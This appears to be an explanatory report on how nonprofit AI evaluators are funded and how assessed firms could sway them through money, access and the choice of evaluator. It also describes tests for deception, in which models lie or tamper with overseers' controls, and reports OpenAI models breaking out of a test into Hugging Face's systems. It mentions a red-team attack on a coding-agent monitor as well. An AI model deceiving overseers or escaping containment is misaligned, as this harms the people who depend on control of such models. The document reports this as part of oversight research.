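# How nonprofit AI evaluators are funded, and whether the firms they assess can influence them through it

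## What AI evaluators do and how an assessed firm's money can reach them

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety practices. Some are businesses and some are government institutes. Several of the best known are nonprofits, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce, both in the United States. Companies cite evaluators' findings when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to include evaluators in statutes. The findings are of little use if the assessed firm could shape them. Nonprofit evaluators often point out that the firms they assess pay them no fee, but money or favours from those firms could still reach them in other ways.

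### An ordinary evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI published a system card for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI had given early access to the model to Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models. According to the summary on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend. In a typical test of this kind, evaluators give the model a goal, let it come across evidence that its overseers want something else, and record whether it lies or tampers with their controls. Apollo compared the results with those of recent OpenAI models and of pre-release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development.

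In such a case, the evaluator rarely has its own copy of the model. Most outside testing has run through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and sends back answers, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator chooses its own methods, which is why OpenAI describes the work as open-ended testing, but the firm decides when access starts and which version of the model the evaluator sees. The firm also edits the system card. In response to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that METR, Apollo and others had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It added that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025), which leaves OpenAI to decide whether to include them. An evaluator can publish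 its own report, but usually under a contract whose terms are not made public.

### Testing, reviewing, auditing and rating

Testing a model, as Apollo did, is only one kind of evaluation. Evaluators also review companies' own risk reports, judging each company's argument that its model is acceptably safe. In a 2025 pilot with Anthropic, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a 2026 review of another Anthropic report, the reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. These kinds of evaluation can overlap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies supplied both internal models and non-public information, then approved which of that information METR could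 disclose.

An audit measures a company against a standard set beforehand. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Some of these authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, although the proposed independence rules would bind those organisations too. The word "audit" has sometimes been used for less formal work. METR corrected this in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots without formal commitments on access.

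Rating requires the least from the company. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies largely on documents they have published, and supplements these with a questionnaire, which OpenAI answered.

A firm can influence an evaluator by withholding something only if the evaluator needs it. A rater who works from public documents needs little or nothing from the firm. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can check many of the tests run on it. But outsiders cannot repeat a review that relies on confidential passages and private interviews, so readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement.

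### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish between two kinds of independence, and the distinction also applies to AI evaluators. An evaluator is independent in fact if the wishes of the assessed firm and of funders don't affect its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew its finances and relationships would trust that judgement. Transluce addresses both in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, where it promises to be open about how funding and relationships "could impact or appear to impact" its research.

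An evaluator's actual independence may not match how independent it looks. A reviewer with friends at Anthropic may write a scrupulous report that outsiders discount, while one with no visible ties may soften a sentence in the hope of being invited back. Outsiders won't know about the softened sentence, and the reviewer may not recognize the bias either, since people are poor judges of their own. Outsiders therefore have to rely on appearances and whatever checks on the findings they can manage.

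METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applied the rules for accountants to METR and concluded that it would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. This is a serious concern about appearance, but it is not evidence that a friendship altered a finding.

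Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. This complaint is about shared beliefs rather than company money, but the same donors can figure in both kinds of complaint. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that charities from the movement and a revolving door of personnel tie the industry to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations.

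A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot pay out profits, which removes one reason to please a customer. But its legal form does little to restrict who donates, what companies supply for free, or where staff hope to work next. Transluce, a nonprofit, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and neither company gave anything itself. METR has stricter rules. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this access as one example.

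### The routes and the pressure

Direct payment is a fee the assessed firm pays the evaluator for the assessment. Indirect funding is money or goods that come from the firm, its owners or its staff and reach the evaluator in any other way. An evaluator's own investments can also tie its wealth to the firm's success, even when nobody has given it anything.

| Route | Who could apply pressure | How |
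|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The assessed firm | Cut the fee, or hire a more agreeable evaluator next time |
| Other contracts | The assessed firm, perhaps through a department with no part in the assessment | End the contract, or hold out the prospect of a larger one |
| Licences and training | The assessed firm, as a customer for the evaluator's software or courses | Cancel, or decline to renew |
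| In-kind support (free model use, computing, equipment, office space) | The assessed firm | Withdraw it, or offer it only to evaluators it likes |
| Grants from funders with AI holdings | The funder's trustees and grant staff | Refuse renewal, or pick grantees whose outlook suits them |
| Gifts from company staff | The donors, above all senior or very wealthy ones | Stop giving, or give to a friendlier evaluator |
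| The evaluator's own investments | Nobody needs to | A harsh finding could lower the value of the holding |

Withdrawing money is the most direct form of pressure and the easiest to detect, since the missing payments are visible in the accounts. It most affects evaluators with few other funders.

The prospect of losing future work can influence an evaluator even if the firm does nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, said that evaluators tell her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). She named no one, and her remark is evidence that evaluators worry about access, but not that any of them changed a report. Future work can also mean a job at the firm for an individual evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence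 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because its employment check misses pending job offers and it does not address the incentive of future access.

Some evaluators do criticize a firm publicly while they still have something to lose by it. In December 2026, a few weeks after Apollo announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had secured the right to explain its working conditions publicly before the pilot began (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

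A firm can also choose agreeable evaluators in the first place, which is harder to see and can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators sincerely disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the firm admits the three least worried. The public then reads three reassuring reports, though no evaluator has softened a finding. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A firm can also select individual staff. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends into its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for screening, but outsiders cannot see how OpenAI applies them. Funders also select evaluators, and one whose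 outlook appeals to no large donor may stay so small that nobody notices it has been left out.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

During 2026 AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic opened its offices to a METR team in October, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's version fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

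An evaluator embedded in an AI firm is better informed but also more reliant on that firm. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions before publication. The term "embedded" also covers quite different relationships. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

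The sums have also grown. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial and operational independence from the assessed firm among the things an evaluator needs. AI companies are also drafting the rules that evaluators work under. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for its assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

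Illinois has passed a law requiring large AI developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. A lenient evaluator could then give a company evidence of compliance as well as good publicity.

### How to judge an evaluator

The work goes best in a fixed order, because each step depends on what the previous one turned up.

1. List the evaluator's income for a particular year, with the source of each item, and include whatever it received free. "We take no money from AI companies" is a claim to check against the accounts, and it may be true while leaving out most of the table above.
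2. Trace each route back to a person or body that could apply pressure. For a foundation, that means finding out what it owns and who decides on renewals. For a large donor, it means finding out where the wealth came from and whether the donor still works at the firm.
3. Test for effects. Compare the evaluator's treatment of firms that support it with its treatment of firms that do not, and look at what it left untested as well as at what it concluded. A conflict of interest does not prove bias, and a handful of fair-looking reports does not rule it out.
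4. Choose safeguards that fit the routes that matter. Recusal, which keeps a person with a conflicting interest out of a particular assessment, can deal with one employee's shares but not with the donor who pays a third of the salaries. Disclosure lets readers discount a gift they know about. It does nothing about a firm that picks its own evaluators, and there the remedy has to change who does the picking.

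## Listing an evaluator's sources of income

No single document shows everything an evaluator receives, so anyone listing its income has to combine partial records. METR's website names many of its donors but gives almost no amounts, while its US tax filing gives amounts without naming donors. It helps to start by choosing a year and identifying which legal entity received the money, since an evaluator may have spent its first years inside another organisation.

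A list of an evaluator's income should have a row for each payment, showing the payer, amount, date, period covered, any purpose attached to it, and source document. Money promised should be kept separate from money received. Free goods should also have a row, even if nobody has published their value.

### Funding pages and announcements

A list of an evaluator's sources of income can start with the evaluator's own website. On its website, METR credits its first large-scale funding to the Audacious Project, a donor group based at TED. The foundations it names include Sijbrandij, Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences, LaCentra-Sumerlin, Astralis and Expa.org. It also thanks the UK government's AI Security Institute, pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which recommends grants to donors), people from the trading firm Jane Street, and David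 Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and Steve Newman. A "small part" of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. METR gives no amounts for any of these sources and says it has many other supporters.

Only the Audacious Project funding has a published figure. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institution RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's own work. The donor group includes the Gates Foundation, ELMA Philanthropies, Emerson Collective, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and the Valhalla Foundation, but METR did not say which of them paid for Canary. The entry in the list can therefore read "Audacious Project, about $17 million" unless one of the donors has published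 its own share.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is more forthcoming about its total. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded this think tank to promote audits of AI companies. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its early donors were:

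- Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy
- Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the Good Forever Foundation
- Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company
- Geoff Ralston and Craig Falls, as individuals
- several current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives

Brundage adds in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies more than half of the money. That is a useful assurance, though one donor could still have given 49%. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards that audits would check, so it has a commercial interest in more auditing. The employees are anonymous, and AVERI does not identify their companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI free use of their models. The list should record this as an offer, because Brundage does not say whether AVERI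 accepted.

Transluce publishes shares of revenue instead of its funders' names. Its figures for gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees count only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave the money. A gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier would fall into the remaining 62% of revenue, about which the policy gives no detail.

Another weakness of all these pages is that the evaluator can rewrite them. Saving a dated copy preserves the current text and makes later changes visible.

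### Tax filings

Most US nonprofits must file a public annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. The form divides revenue into categories, chiefly contributions, fees for services and investment income. In its 2024 return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR reported revenue of $13,639,155. Contributions made up 99.7% of this and investment income the rest, with no fees for services. These figures are consistent with METR's statement that it accepts no money from AI companies, but they can't confirm it, because a company's donation would also count as a contribution. Charities must tell the tax authorities who their large donors are, but may leave the names out of the public copy.

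Revenue on Form 990 also excludes some in-kind support, including donated services and the free use of equipment. The $13.6 million therefore probably doesn't include the value of the free model use that METR receives from companies.

The 2024 return does not directly match the announcements. The $17 million from the Audacious Project was larger than METR's entire revenue for 2024, so METR must have booked at least part of it in another year. The return also shows no fee from the European AI Office, presumably because that contract came later. METR's net assets at the end of the year equaled its surplus for the year, $5,404,631, which suggests that this legal entity began 2024 with nothing and that METR's earlier work was funded through another entity's accounts.

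FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches and tests the safety of AI models, discloses a similar gap. For most of 2022 it operated under Players Philanthropy Fund, its fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives money on a project's behalf). FAR.AI's page *We are committed to transparency* provides its own tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and directs readers to the sponsor for the earlier period.

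The tax return of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks and studies trends in the industry, could make it look like a tiny organisation. The return, signed by an Epoch director in November 2025 and republished by the tax-data site Civic Intelligence, is a Form 990-EZ, the short version for organisations with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000. Yet Epoch's website lists grants of $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025. The most likely explanation is that a different legal entity was still receiving the grants during the period the return covers.

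Where the filing does match the organisation, its categories can show income that a donor list leaves out. SecureBio, which studies biological threats and tests what AI models know about them, had revenue of $7,324,329 in 2024, according to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*. Contributions made up 93% of this. Fees for services were $326,249, up from $18,529 a year earlier. The figures do not identify the customers, but the increase is large enough to justify asking who they were.

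Evaluators based outside the United States, such as SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, may not file the American form. A reader can instead check the company or charity register in the evaluator's home country, though evaluators may have to disclose much less there.

### Funders' records

Charities can withhold their donors' names, so it often works better to search the donors' records. Large grantmakers publish databases of their grants, and US foundations and charities list their grantees in their tax returns. These records can considerably change the list of an evaluator's known funders.

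In January 2026, for example, FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters but doesn't say how much each committed: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund, so that fund should be flagged on the list however small its grant was.

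Coefficient's database gives the missing amounts for one of the five. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces an entry from September 2025 for $28,675,000 over three years. Another entry, in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, is for $6,650,000 over two years to pay for events and outreach. The two grants total $35.3 million, which is more than the headline figure for all the supporters. Unless FAR.AI's commitments for the year were above $70 million, Coefficient provided most of them. The grants average about $12.9 million a year if spread evenly, while FAR.AI's entire spending in 2024 was $8.6 million, according to tax data copied by Longterm Wiki. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff, so its costs will have risen. But someone reading the phrase "multi-funder support" would have little idea how much of the money comes from one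 funder.

Databases also tend to describe a grant's purpose in more detail than tax returns do. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, explains that one of its grants pays for tests of AI manipulation that FAR.AI is developing for the European AI Office. A tax return may give only a category. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles such returns, lists the largest payment to FAR.AI for 2025 as $14,420,253 for "public, societal benefit".

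That payment came from the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. These are accounts into which people put money for charity and from which they later recommend grants. The return names the trust but not the person or body behind the account. The $14.4 million could be part of Coefficient's grant or someone else's money, so adding it to the $35.3 million might count the same dollars twice. Small gifts can also lose their donors' names. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the donation platform every.org passes gifts on to METR in batches. Grantmakers also give through one another, and the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who funds work on AI safety, warns that its totals repeat some money for this reason.

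Comparing the grants traced so far with the evaluator's total contributions shows how much is still missing. SecureBio reported $11.1 million in contributions for 2023 and 2024 together. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* finds $4.6 million in grants to it from eight grantmakers over those years, led by the Good Ventures Foundation ($1.9 million), the Aphorism Foundation ($1.2 million) and Founders Pledge ($0.9 million). The grantmakers' returns therefore account for roughly 42% of those contributions. Some of the rest may appear in returns for other financial years, and some probably came from individuals, who file no such forms.

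Sites that compile these records make searching quicker, but they contain mistakes. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $548,000 grant to METR in 2025. The site's automatic check matched that amount to a 2023 grant to SecureBio from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the site marked the METR entry as only partly confirmed. Both grants may be real, but a list of METR's income should include this one only if it appears in the fund's own records.

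Bak-Coleman's interactive map shows the money and staff connecting AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to make it, calls it far from exhaustive, and asks readers to report errors. Each connection links to its source, so the map is a good index of documents to check.

### Papers and system cards

Research papers usually thank their funders at the end. FAR.AI promises to use these acknowledgements to disclose when paid consulting has informed its research, and Transluce promises to disclose free computing in any research that uses it. Acknowledgements can link particular support to a particular finding, which the annual accounts never do. But they rarely include amounts, and they may omit a general grant that pays the salaries of everyone involved because it was not for that paper. Work that doesn't lead to a public paper has no acknowledgements,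 and FAR.AI notes that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models.

System cards help to establish which evaluators a company has worked with, and so whose finances are worth examining. They are much less useful for finding out who paid, and they leave out any outside tests that the company chose not to mention.

Many outside evaluators have no role in a company's release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of how companies and outsiders report on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, drew on 186 company release reports and 248 outside sources. It found the companies' reporting sparse and often superficial. Someone who looked for evaluators only in system cards would miss much of the outside work.

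### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces funding across the whole field. It links each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the company tested its own model. That leaves about 166 others, or roughly two per system card.

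The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different companies' system cards. In some cases an evaluator had received funding from a developer whose models it helped evaluate. The study's abstract gives no count of these cases, so we can't conclude that they are typical.

Funding for the outside work came repeatedly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Even random giving would produce some clustering, so the researchers compared the actual funding with random allocation and found it significantly more concentrated. The study relied on what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true pattern could be more or less concentrated than the disclosures show.

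This result doesn't show why funding is concentrated. A few funders may be deliberately shaping the field, or very few wealthy people and institutions may want to pay for this work. Either way, concentration matters in practice because an evaluator that loses one of these funders has few others to turn to. Counting evaluations also gives an afternoon's benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert testing, so the 68% measures how often companies cite their own tests, not how much scrutiny outsiders supplied.

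### Eight evaluators compared

The table below lists what seven nonprofits have published about their funding. It also includes Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit project and has since changed its legal form. The amounts are not directly comparable because some are revenue for one year, others are multi-year pledges, and Epoch's is the sum of donations since 2022.

| Evaluator | Published amounts | Main named sources | Missing from these records | Records |
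|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million revenue in 2024; about $17 million from the Audacious Project, announced October 2024 | Audacious Project; Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences and other foundations; UK AI Security Institute; European AI Office contract | Amounts for all other donors and for the contract | METR; ProPublica |
| Epoch AI | $50.1 million in donations, June 2022 to October 2026 | Coefficient Giving ($47.8 million); Survival and Flourishing Fund; Jaan Tallinn | Amount of a Schmidt Sciences grant; value of company contracts; donations under $70,000 | Epoch AI's *Funders* |
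| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom and others | Amount from each donor; names of AI company staff who gave | Kahn; Brundage |
| SecureBio | $7.3 million revenue in 2024 | Good Ventures, Aphorism Foundation, Founders Pledge | Sources of over half its contributions; customers who paid $326,249 in fees | Impala; Grantable |
| Transluce | Shares only, for 2025 | Employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%) | Revenue in dollars; sources of the other 62% | Transluce |
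| FAR.AI | $24.3 million revenue in 2024; over $30 million promised in 2025 | Coefficient Giving ($35.3 million in two multi-year grants); Schmidt Sciences; AI Safety Fund | Amounts from the other main supporters | Longterm Wiki; *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| SaferAI | No total found | No donor list found | Total income; amount from each donor | Manifund |
| Apollo Research | No total found | No donor list found | Total income; amount from each donor | None |

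SaferAI's row contains little information, but its fundraising page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, includes a funder's reasoning, which few records do. A grantmaker praised the team's experience and its connections with policymakers, worried that rapid growth could strain its inexperienced leadership, and was willing in principle to fund at least the next $300,000 that SaferAI needed. This is evidence of a funder's interest, not of income. The place to look for Apollo's early grants is the records of its funders and of any charity that handled the money while Apollo was a nonprofit project.

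Several funders support more than one of the eight evaluators. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch, AVERI and FAR.AI, and SecureBio's largest traced grants came from Good Ventures, a foundation that gives largely on Coefficient's advice. Schmidt Sciences has funded METR, Epoch and FAR.AI. Jaan Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded at least four of the eight. This overlap is consistent with the ICML study, although these evaluators are not a random sample.

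### How much Epoch depends on one donor

Funder concentration is the share of an evaluator's income that comes from its largest source or few largest sources. Of the evaluators in the table, Epoch is the easiest to calculate this for, because it lists each donation of $70,000 or more with a date and, with one exception, an amount. Its largest donor's share is the sum of that donor's stated amounts divided by the sum of all stated amounts.

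As of November 2026, the stated donations come to $50,056,707. Coefficient Giving gave $47,845,707 of this in nine grants, or 95.6%. The results by year are:

| Year | Stated donations | From Coefficient Giving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | $1,960,000 | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,211,123 | $7,111,123 | 99% |
| 2024 | $4,212,488 | $4,132,488 | 98% |
| 2025 | $9,955,000 | $8,570,000 | 86% |
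| 2026, to October | $26,718,096 | $26,072,096 | 98% |
| All years | $50,056,707 | $47,845,707 | 96% |

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were the next largest source but gave far less, $1,246,000 or about 2.5%. This figure combines the two because Tallinn's money has paid for grants that the fund recommended. The sources for 2025 look somewhat more varied because five other donors each gave between $85,000 and $600,000.

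A single grant can change these figures. In October 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch $22.7 million, nearly half the list's total. The same calculation a month earlier would have given 93%. The yearly figures are rougher still, because Epoch gives the date of each grant but not the period it covers. If the October grant is meant to last three years, as Coefficient's largest grant to FAR.AI is, counting all of it in 2026 overstates that year's income and understates the next two years'.

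The page gives no amount for Epoch's December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences and leaves out donations below $70,000. These omissions matter less for this question, because the missing gifts would have to total more than $3.1 million to bring Coefficient's share of donations below 90%.

So the figure is a sound measure of how much Epoch relies on one donor for its donations. If Coefficient declined to renew, Epoch would have to replace nearly all of them. The figure doesn't show whether Coefficient has ever used this dependence to influence Epoch's research, or whether Coefficient's own money is linked to Anthropic shares.

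The 96% figure also leaves out payments from AI companies, because Epoch AI lists contracts with several of them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gives no amounts. If those contracts and Epoch's other paid work had brought in $13.7 million since 2022, Coefficient's share of income from donations and paid work combined would be 75%, and more than a fifth of that income would have come from customers. If they had brought in almost nothing, Coefficient's share would still be about 96%, and Epoch's list of donations would look the same in both cases.

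## Checking income from contracts, licences, training and membership fees

An evaluator's accounts may report fees from AI companies and government departments on the same line, without showing what each customer bought. What they bought matters because some purchases give a customer more influence than others. A company that pays for one report can decline to order another, and a company that commissions a test may own that test for years.

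### Paid assessments

The simplest kind of earned income is direct payment for an assessment, in cash or in kind. OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the results, according to a summary of its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) by Stan Ventures, a marketing company. OpenAI also reviews drafts for confidential or risky material. Anthropic's payments to Accenture are also direct.

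METR refuses such fees, but Apollo thinks evaluators should charge them. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until better mechanisms exist, and says evaluation should follow the model of larger, established industries. An evaluator that works for nothing is in effect using its donors' money to work for a rich company, and it can run only as many tests as those donors will fund. When Apollo left its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, it similarly expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026).

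The main objection is that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient if they want repeat business. Apollo refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, but this removes the incentive only within the current contract. Suppose a company spends $800,000 a year on an evaluator's tests, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $240,000 of next year's revenue, even though every fee was fixed in advance. That is 15% of annual income for an evaluator that takes in $1.6 million, but only 1.5% for one that takes in $16 million. Apollo hasn't published the figures needed to calculate its own percentage.

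"Fair market value" is also hard to check when there are few buyers and sellers. If a company pays far more than the work is worth, the excess is really a donation. If it pays far less, the evaluator's other funders are subsidising the company. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its customers, and it spends any profit mainly on its public research. This protects its donors' money, but some of the public research may then rely on profits earned from AI companies.

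Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic findings about what models can do. These findings attract press attention, and they can suit developers because a frightening ability is also an impressive one. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. An evaluator hoping for more work might therefore exaggerate a model's abilities while judging the company's safeguards too leniently. Anyone checking paid reports for bias should look for both.

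### Selling safety products to companies under test

Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (February 2026) introduced Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). A later version can block dangerous actions as they happen, such as deleting a code repository. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a free edition and a paid one for large organisations. Watcher works immediately with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

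Apollo did not name Anthropic or OpenAI as a buyer at that launch. But its product team is prioritising companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, and both fit that description. If either bought Watcher, Apollo could lose that subscription as well as its next testing contract.

Watcher creates a conflict of interest even if neither company buys it. Businesses have more reason to pay for a monitor if they believe coding agents misbehave, so Apollo could profit from alarming findings about the agents it tests.

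Apollo could also profit from finding flaws in a rival product. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* says that in September 2026, after a pilot with Anthropic, Apollo ran a pilot in which it attacked OpenAI's Codex auto-review to find weaknesses. Apollo describes this as testing a monitor, so the system does some of the same work as Watcher. A poor result could make Watcher look better, and anything Apollo learned in confidence might help it improve Watcher. Nothing suggests that Apollo misused the work. It has been helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities, and it now plans to concentrate on embedded evaluations.

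Apollo keeps its product arm separate from its research, which should help if the researchers don't see sales figures and the product team doesn't see confidential test results. But both arms belong to the same company, which raised money from investors to build the product, Watcher. It is worth asking whether the evaluation staff hold shares or options whose value depends on Watcher's sales.

### FrontierMath: a benchmark commissioned by OpenAI

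FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI built it from new, unpublished problems so that models could not have memorised the answers. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems for the main benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, set out the terms:

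- OpenAI owned all 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a planned set of 50. Such a set is called a holdout.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch could not show the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's role.

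Epoch asked for that last permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. For about six weeks, readers could therefore think that no AI company was involved in FrontierMath. OpenAI then reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the arrangement became a scandal in January, when an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians writing the problems had not been told about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In a fuller statement, Epoch conceded that many contributors did not know an AI company was paying, although the contract had never stopped Epoch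 from telling them. So OpenAI's terms explain why the public wasn't told its name, but Epoch was responsible for not telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Some might have refused the work or asked for more money had they known.

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of OpenAI's claims, told *Fortune* that the company should disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and this one, as Besiroglu described it, did not clearly rule out running the test repeatedly during development and keeping whichever version of the model scored best.

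The holdout was meant to settle such doubts, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model independently, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

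In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer called the planned holdout an illusion because OpenAI would see the 50 problems without their solutions. It could then pay other mathematicians to solve them, a chance its rivals would not have. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

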